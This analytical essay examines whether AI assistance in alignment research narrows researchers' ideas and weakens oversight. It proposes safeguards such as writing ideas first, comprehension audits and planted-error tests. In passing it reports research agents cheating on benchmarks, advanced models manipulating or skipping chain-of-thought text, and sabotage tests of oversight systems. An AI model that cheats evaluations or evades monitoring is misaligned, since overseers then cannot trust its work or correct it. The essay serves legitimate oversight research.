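In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) favor AI that does research with people over AI that improves itself. They want developers to train AI specifically for this collaboration, from the first ideas to the experiments. Such a partnership could protect or reduce the variety of people's ideas. In one of the creativity experiments, collective diversity fell when AI supplied the ideas, but not when it refined ideas people already had.

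People's role may also shrink as a plan proceeds. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe an early stage in which agents run experiments while people choose the targets and interpret the evidence. Later, agents would also invent research directions and measures of success. People would then act like a funding agency, which reads what its grant holders send and decides what to fund next.

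### How much of the work does AI do now?

The leading AI companies seem to be in the early stage but are moving quickly. Anthropic published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

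To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was. The 26% therefore depends on Claude's assessment of its own role.

IT之家 also reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 of the agents' transcripts a week for a closer look and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers. This system seems designed to catch dangerous behaviour, so people may check the quality of the research in other ways, but the figures give an idea of the volume they face.

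OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight-hour day of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

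OpenAI staff now also ask one another for less help. Several teams held office hours for problems with experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI treats this as a sign that agents have removed a bottleneck. An Anthropic employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) saw a downside to a similar change, calling each small request that goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". If researchers take a broken script to an agent instead of a colleague, they may be less likely to be asked why the experiment is worth running.

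Some staff say they no longer understand their own work. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. Willison (2026) quotes another OpenAI researcher, Karel D'Oosterlinck, who said the company's coding agent made many technical choices in an experiment that he could not have made without much more effort.

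These remarks come from a few people and may not be typical. They also concern lost understanding, which doesn't necessarily mean narrower ideas. A researcher who never reads code may have more time to think about what to study. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could shrink this gap by freeing people's time and leaving detailed records of every step, but it could also widen it if agents produce more work, or more errors, than people can review.

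### An argument in four steps

The worry that AI assistance weakens oversight by narrowing people's ideas depends on four claims:

1. Sound oversight needs ideas that the AI did not supply.
2. AI assistance leaves overseers with fewer of these ideas.
3. The overseer and the AI then miss the same things.
4. Nothing else catches what they both miss.

The need for outside ideas is clearest when someone has to judge a whole research programme. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the important hard-to-supervise tasks. It includes deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Suppose an AI assistant has run 40 experiments on a model's honesty, all in English. A reader can check every experiment and find no mistake. To see that the model might lie more in another language, she has to think of an experiment the assistant didn't run.

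Catching many other errors requires knowledge but little originality. An overseer who knows that models can read file names may notice that an agent has given away the purpose of a test in a file name, and she can reject the test without inventing a better one. The first claim is therefore true of only some parts of oversight.

Evidence for the second claim is weaker for researchers than for writers and toy designers. In the broadest analysis of the creativity experiments, AI help made people's work only slightly more alike. The studies of papers and grant proposals can't show that AI caused the patterns they found. None of this research measured alignment researchers' ideas before and after they began using AI.

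It is also unclear how many unusual ideas researchers would have without AI. Chen and colleagues had a language model score the novelty of training methods for two alignment problems. Ideas from experienced researchers scored 36 and 41 out of 100, while the winning methods from AI agents scored 39 and 42. These ratings may be unreliable, since Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists found that AI models and scientists often disagreed about research ideas. But the scores are still a reason not to assume that an expert without AI would have thought of something the agents missed.

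### What happens when two checkers miss the same errors?

The third claim concerns correlated errors. Suppose a researcher and an AI system check the same results, and each misses a share p of the errors. If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

When r is 0, knowing which errors one checker missed tells us nothing about the other, and both miss p². When r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The formula then gives p² + p − p² = p, so the second checker adds nothing. For 100 errors and p = 0.2, each checker alone misses 20:

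| Correlation (r) | Errors that both miss | Extra errors the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many errors get through as at 0, although neither checker has become any worse.

A weaker checker can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if her mistakes overlap less with the AI's. Suppose the AI misses 20 of the 100 errors, and a researcher working alone misses 50, independently of the AI. Then 10 errors get past both. With the AI's help, the researcher might miss only 20, but if her misses then have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, 12 errors get past both. The help would bring that number below 10 only if the correlation stayed below 0.375.

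No study has measured these correlations for alignment researchers, but the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large they can be. A wrong suggestion raised inexperienced radiologists' error rate from about 20% to 80%. If an AI with that influence were wrong in a fifth of cases, the correlation between its errors and theirs would be about 0.5. Very experienced radiologists were wrong 54% of the time after a wrong suggestion, so for them the correlation would be about 0.3. The researchers had planted the wrong suggestions, so the extra errors were probably caused mainly by the advice and not by the difficulty of particular X-rays.

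This correlation came from following advice and can arise even if nobody's ideas have narrowed. An overseer who reads the AI's verdict before forming her own may miss what it missed, however original she is. The evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence that long-term AI use makes researchers think like their assistants.

Asking another AI system to check the work may not help much, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues compared models using a measure that removes the agreement expected when both are usually right. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and this trend held across subjects. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and it also seemed to hold for models with a different internal design. Difficult questions explained little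 of the trend.

The models in that study are old by the standards of late 2026, and its similarity score is not the r in the formula. But the trend is worrying because people also find better models' mistakes the hardest to catch. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced. Two copies of one model can still disagree, especially if they have different instructions, but we expect them to miss more of the same mistakes than models from different companies would.

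### What else could catch the misses?

In most sciences, further experiments eventually expose a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, though they had no good evidence for it. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea.

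Alignment researchers can't always wait for such a correction. If they wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, a company may release it before anyone finds the mistake. But Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies mainly to that final judgement. Researchers can find many smaller mistakes safely, for example by repeating an experiment or trying a method on another model.

Some errors are likely to survive human checks even if overseers keep their skills and variety of ideas. Training on people's approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't, an effect that Bowkis and colleagues call "optimisation pressure". They expect it to become a bigger problem as agents take on work that people find harder to judge.

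Other checks catch some of what people miss. An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads every proposed change to the company's code. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so AI and human mistakes were at least partly different. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to check their research agents for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods. We can't tell from the monitors' results how much cheating they missed, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

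Developers often read a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a task, for signs that it is misbehaving. This important check may be getting weaker. Fortune (2026) reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company can rely on it less and less. Some advanced models can manipulate that text or complete complex tasks without producing it.

So the fourth claim is too strong for research in general. It is closest to true for the most important question in alignment, which is whether a capable model will behave well in a situation nobody can safely test.

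### Agents that beat experienced researchers

The study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence against the worry. In August 2026, they reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five of these automated alignment researchers worked on each problem at the same time, for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score.

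Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. If a model scored 40% before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or half of the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

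The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

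Giving agents human ideas as starting points did not help either, even when five agents each received a different one. Agents that explored a wider range of methods did not score higher. Scores kept rising even though the agents' methods were often very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

If these results held for all alignment research, an overseer's own ideas would matter little, and losing some would do little harm. But the study has several limits, most of which Chen and colleagues point out. For example, the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score, and had two days to do so, while the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct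 contest.

The agents' score also comes from the best of about 150 methods, so luck inflated it. Suppose luck typically moves a score up or down by 2 points. The best of 150 equally good methods would then look about 5 points better than it is, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, about 2 points better. The agents' methods also improved the models' behaviour in a separate audit that Chen and colleagues had not used to choose them, so the score wasn't all luck. But the agents' true lead over the researchers is uncertain.

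In the test of starting points, one extra idea from an experienced researcher added nothing measurable. This does not show that human ideas are useless. Every run began with a review of published research, so even the agents without a human starting point could build on years of human work.

The most important limitation is that the benchmarks were public, so other people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues also had agents train against a single benchmark, and the results did not carry over to other tests. This means variety mattered in the tests, though not in the training methods. An overseer whose ideas had narrowed could do harm by choosing five benchmarks that all measure the same thing, and no amount of searching by agents would reveal the mistake.

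### Would the result hold for more open questions?

An earlier study by Wen and colleagues (2026) points in the same direction. In it, nine copies of Claude looked for ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the copies of Claude closed 97% in 800 total hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

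People had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. The two studies also had different results on variety. Varied, vague starting points helped Wen and colleagues' agents, but different human ideas did not help Chen and colleagues' agents. One possible reason is that a vague hint leaves an agent free to explore, while a complete proposal ties it to one method. Chen and colleagues' agents also had a shared literature review, which may have already given them enough alternatives.

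There is some evidence that AI can make research decisions without a fixed score. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while investigating a problem with Claude. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, given information about how the session had ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general. Using one Claude model to grade another could also favour choices that Claude models tend to make.

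Agents did worse in a test that was closer to open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes giving agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer agents may do better. But in this test the agents had to decide what to try and when to change course, which benchmark designers partly decide in advance.

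### Which questions can a computer settle?

Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which a checker needs no original ideas. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. The check works the same way if an AI found the proof, and even if every mathematician uses the same AI. A reader can know that the proof is valid without following the argument.

A person still has to check that the theorem covers what she wants to know. Suppose an AI proves that a monitoring program will block every action on a list of 500 dangerous actions. Even if the proof is correct, the monitored model can still cause harm through an action not on the list. Someone has to think of the missing action, and the proof checker can't help with that.

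Other alignment questions resemble proofs to different degrees:

| Question | How to check the answer | What the overseer must think of herself |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program block every action on this list? | A computer-checked proof | Actions missing from the list |
| Does a training method reduce lying on these five benchmarks? | Run the benchmarks again | Kinds of lying that they don't measure |
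| Why does the method work? | Run experiments that could rule out an explanation | Rival explanations |
| Will a model that is honest in tests be honest when the stakes are high? | Indirect evidence only | Ways in which the two situations differ |
| Has the research covered every serious way the model could fail? | No known test | Failures that nobody has studied |

AI assistance is least risky near the top of the table, where an overseer with few ideas of her own can still reject a wrong answer. Checking an answer near the bottom depends heavily on her own ideas.

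Carlsmith similarly distinguishes between research that improves a number, research that resembles ordinary experimental science, and "conceptual" research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging experiments in other sciences. He proposes automating this part first. AI agents could then run large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research, for example by testing whether debates between AI systems help people reach correct conclusions.

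Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. Methods such as debate break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the easier questions still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Someone also has to combine the answers, and current methods don't handle answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. The disagreement is partly about whether a method that works on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them. Experiments can provide evidence on that, but no benchmark can check the final judgement about whether it will.

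Carlsmith also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which work in their field is good. He sees this as a reason to doubt human evaluation of conceptual research. The disagreement is also useful, because a company that hears it knows the question is still open. If those researchers came to rely on similar AI systems, they might agree more without judging any better, and the company could mistake their agreement for evidence that a model is safe.

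## What could keep the overseer's judgement independent?

When people write down their ideas before consulting AI, those ideas probably depend less on the AI's ideas, but the evidence comes from short creative tasks. Support for most safeguards for judgement and skill comes from plausible arguments and research on older kinds of automation. None of the studies described here tested a safeguard on alignment researchers.

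### Own ideas before the AI's

A researcher could list five experiments of her own before asking an assistant for more. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this order with 60 people who had to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three ideas alone.

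The people who wrote first had ideas that overlapped less with the AI's (d = 0.75) and felt more strongly that their lists were their own. They spent just under 12 minutes on the task, compared with just under 10 for the others. Their individual lists were not clearly more varied.

Some of this difference may come from the measure. Qin and colleagues measured each idea's similarity to every suggestion the person had received, then used the length of the vector of similarities as the score, which tends to rise with the number of suggestions. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores 0.6, but with nine such suggestions it scores 0.9. People who had AI from the start may simply have requested more suggestions. The study also didn't compare participants' ideas with one another, so it can't show that writing first keeps a group's ideas varied. In the comparison of ChatGPT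 with a deck of cards, people who wrote first converged as much as the rest.

How the AI responds to a person's own idea also seems to matter. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, people in three groups each began with their own idea for a new use of car parts, such as cameras or sensors. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the ideas of one group, gave suggestions to another, and offered the third analogies and questions. Ideas became less varied after rewriting and more varied after analogies and questions, and the final gap between those two groups was large (d = 0.76). The researchers also read 20 conversations from each group, and in those from the rewriting group, 90% of people simply accepted the new version.

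Answering questions took much more mental effort than receiving a rewrite (d = 0.86), though participants seemed to enjoy it. People who chatted freely with the model produced equally varied ideas with less effort. The argument for using questions is therefore that they led to better ideas than people had alone (d = 0.36), while free chat did not.

### AI before the choice, not after it

People can waste AI's help by waiting until the very end to use it. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 three-person teams designed products. They spent 15 minutes gathering ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on review. Some teams had a language model only while gathering ideas, and others only while choosing and developing them.

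Experts rated the teams with early access clearly higher (g = 0.62). Those teams had about 20 distinct ideas when they began to choose, compared with about four in teams without AI, and they cut the list to fewer than three. Teams with late access chose from a small pool and then used the model to search again. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but experts did not rate the proposals detectably higher. Huang and colleagues argue that these teams kept the late ideas without comparing them because comparison would have taken time from developing the proposals they already had.

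This doesn't contradict the experiment on health claims, in which everyone saw the AI's ideas before making a final selection. Together, the two studies suggest that a researcher should write her own ideas, then ask for the AI's, and only then choose, but neither study tested that full sequence. The teams with early access had the model from the first minute, and the main results concern the quality of their products, not how similar different teams' products were.

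People could also choose the problem themselves. Terwiesch and colleagues found that product ideas became more diverse when a person identified a specific problem and the model explored solutions to it, although giving the model varied starting points also worked. An overseer worried about lies in very long conversations might choose to work on that problem, then ask her assistant for ways to test for them.

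Rewarding unusual proposals is another option. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that people in experiments may accept the first suggestion because they want to finish quickly and gain nothing by being different.

### Keeping some work free of AI

A laboratory could ask some researchers to work without AI. In the earlier invented example, 30 people with the same assistant came up with 35 distinct experiments. If five of them worked without it and each listed three experiments that nobody else had, the group would have 45. But those five would list fewer experiments than they would with the assistant, and the average rating of their experiments would be lower.

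It would be easier to keep a few projects unassisted and let everyone use AI on the rest, but habits from the assisted work may carry over. In the small study that followed students for 30 days, the ideas of those who had used ChatGPT remained more alike after they stopped. Researchers who don't use AI also read AI-assisted papers and talk to colleagues who use it, so their ideas would be only partly independent.

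### Answering before the AI does

Several safeguards aim to stop people from accepting an AI's verdict without judging it. Mitchell and colleagues list "pre-commitment" tools, which hide the AI's recommendation until the person has recorded her own. For example, a reviewer might have to mark an analysis as sound or faulty before she can open the AI's assessment.

Her first answer is then not anchored on that assessment, but she can still abandon that answer a moment later. The record is most useful if every disagreement leads to a second look, whatever she decides after reading the AI's view. But judging all 1,000 analyses in the earlier example would take about 167 hours, five times as long as checking a random 200.

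Other interfaces raise objections before an important approval. The system might ask what evidence would change the overseer's mind, or which assumption the approval depends on. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest short prompts to look for contradictions. Neither paper reports how many more errors people catch this way. The questions in the car-parts experiment made people think harder about their own ideas, which is encouraging, but finding a flaw in someone else's analysis is a different task. If the model that did the work also raises the objections, it will probably miss many of the flaws it missed the first time.

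People may also dislike these interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance. Lin and colleagues expect some people to type stock answers to get past the prompt and others to avoid the checks altogether. They consider this a rational response to employers who reward speed, and recommend interrupting people only when a task is new, uncertain or high-stakes. This is sensible advice, but they have no data on how often people bypass such prompts.

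### Does personal accountability help?

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues as evidence that people who see themselves as accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues give no effect size. The finding is also about people who feel accountable, and putting someone's name on an approval form doesn't guarantee that they will feel that way.

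Motivation has limits. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not stop them from adopting wrong ones. Holding an overseer accountable can even be harmful if she can't check the work. Lin and colleagues warn that she then protects the institution by giving it someone to blame, while the system remains ungoverned. They would move responsibility to whoever designed the role.

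Mitchell and colleagues also propose changing the reviewer's job so that she does not benefit from an approval and her employer does not set targets that reward volume. In alignment research, this would mean someone whose paper depends on a result is not the only person to check it.

### Practice and tests without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying task without AI, or by rotating between assisted and unassisted versions of it, but they report no trials of either. The experience of Go professionals, who study with programs but play without them, offers indirect support.

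Practising without AI may reduce a researcher's output less than it seems. Suppose AI doubles her speed and she works without it a tenth of the time. Her output falls from 2 units to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, a loss of 5%. The loss can't exceed 10%, however fast the AI makes her. A newcomer would need much more unaided time, because she has to acquire the skill before she can maintain it.

Lin and colleagues define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the least a person must understand about a task to oversee it meaningfully. A software developer, for example, doesn't need to remember the exact syntax of a programming language but must know how the program could fail. The overseer must be able to find faults in an output that looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when work should stop. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness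 in another.

One proposal is to test people without AI. Developers might diagnose a planted bug or explain what caused a past incident, and doctors might review patient charts with planted errors. If people fail, the institution should redesign the tool, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone else.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a certain level, but they offer no measurements of such a level. If oversight declines gradually instead, an institution that sets a pass mark for understanding is choosing how many missed errors it will tolerate.

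### How would a comprehension audit work?

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues turned the idea of unaided tests into a detailed proposal for the leading AI companies:

1. Outside experts spend about two weeks learning a laboratory's systems.
2. They choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. They may pick it at random, for its importance, or because there are signs that nobody read it closely.
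3. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that people have little time to cram.
4. They question the responsible people for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers.
5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
6. After a failure, the team pauses work on the contribution, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures can suspend all of a unit's releases.

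The team needs deep knowledge of the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for its decisions, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. It does not have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the industry currently understands. Somebody on the team must be able to answer each important question, but no one person has to know everything. Teams can appeal, though the pause continues in the meantime. A failure should not count against anyone's performance review.

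These audits are only a proposal, and there are no results from real ones. Random selection could find widespread problems with fairly few audits. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Seventeen audits give a 99% chance when f is 25%, but it takes 90 when f is 5%. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting initial training and the work of providing access.

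### Would passing show judgement or good recall?

A team could pass partly by remembering what an AI told it, which isn't necessarily bad, since people can learn from explanations. But the AI's explanation may omit a flaw that the work also omits, and the team may then repeat that explanation fluently.

Follow-up questions give some protection. Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team whose program ranks trained models and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes unfinished runs. The team fails the audit after the auditor asks to see where this happens and a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores, so an unfinished run could be promoted.

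In Bodkin and colleagues' other fictional case, an engineer sees a strange result, reruns the test on a different machine and reports only the second result. She can list possible causes but can't justify excluding the first run. The team passes because the rules handle errors of scientific judgement separately, through recommendations. Bodkin and colleagues want a clear signal of lost understanding and worry that punishing bad judgement would encourage people to hide problems.

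Those are fair reasons, but they mean that passing does not show independent judgement. The tiers also require deeper knowledge of how a team built something than of what its results show, though understanding the results may matter more for alignment research.

Auditors could add questions that the team can't answer from memory. They might change one detail of the experiment and ask the team to predict the result, or show it a version of the analysis with a new error. They could also ask which explanation would make the conclusion wrong and what experiment would test it. The answers would show whether anyone had considered explanations that weren't on the AI's list.

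### What could a laboratory measure?

To track variety, a laboratory could ask researchers to write proposals on the same question, first alone and then with AI. People who don't know which proposals involved AI would sort them by experiment and count the distinct experiments across the whole group. Embeddings could help with the sorting but could easily miss a difference in control conditions.

To test judgement, the laboratory could plant errors in AI-written reports and count how many of them reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but this could mean that the AI has improved. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because whoever planted them knows the right answer. They need to resemble real mistakes, and the laboratory must remove them before anyone relies on the report. A small test also gives only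 a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Chan and colleagues propose a harsher test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments in a closed environment and counts how often its oversight systems detect the sabotage. They also suggest comparing the number of defects found in AI-produced work under different levels of review. This comparison uses real work, but it leaves out defects that nobody has found. It could also make careful review look useless if people review the riskiest work most carefully.

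To track skill, the laboratory could set new problems of similar difficulty every few months and have people solve them without AI. Testing them in the first hour and again after several days would help distinguish a temporary dip from a lost skill. All these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may start working for the score if it affects their careers.

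### A study of alignment researchers

One randomized study could test all three harms. For a year, half the researchers would use AI as they liked. The others would plan, analyse and check their research without using any AI except the models they were studying. Each group would include experienced researchers and newcomers, and everyone would take the same kinds of tests at the start and the end.

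| Suspected harm | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Propose experiments on a new question, using the tools allowed during the year | The AI group proposes fewer distinct, useful experiments than an equally large group without AI |
| Accepting instead of judging | Review reports with planted errors, some with an AI verdict attached and some without | The AI group misses more errors than the other group when a wrong verdict is attached, but not when there is no verdict |
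| Deskilling | Find errors and plan an analysis after three days without AI | Experienced people in the AI group lose more ground against their own earlier scores |
| Failure to acquire skill | The same unaided test | Newcomers in the AI group improve less than other newcomers |

In the review test, some people would see each report with a verdict and others would see it without one, so that the difficulty of the reports could not explain the result. To test the safeguards as well as the harms, a third group could use AI but write its own ideas first, record its judgements before seeing the AI's, and practise without AI every week.

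The study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the pooled one from the creativity experiments (d = 0.334). The tests at the start could reduce this to just over 70 if people's first and final scores had a correlation of 0.7. But colleagues share ideas, so it would be better to assign whole teams, which would raise the number again. Several laboratories would probably have to take part.

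Few companies would give up AI for a year when their competitors use it for most of their research. Some participants in the unassisted group would break the rules or drop out, so the analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. A laboratory that can't spare anyone for that long could begin with the review test, which would take a day and show how often its staff approve a planted error because an AI has called the report sound.
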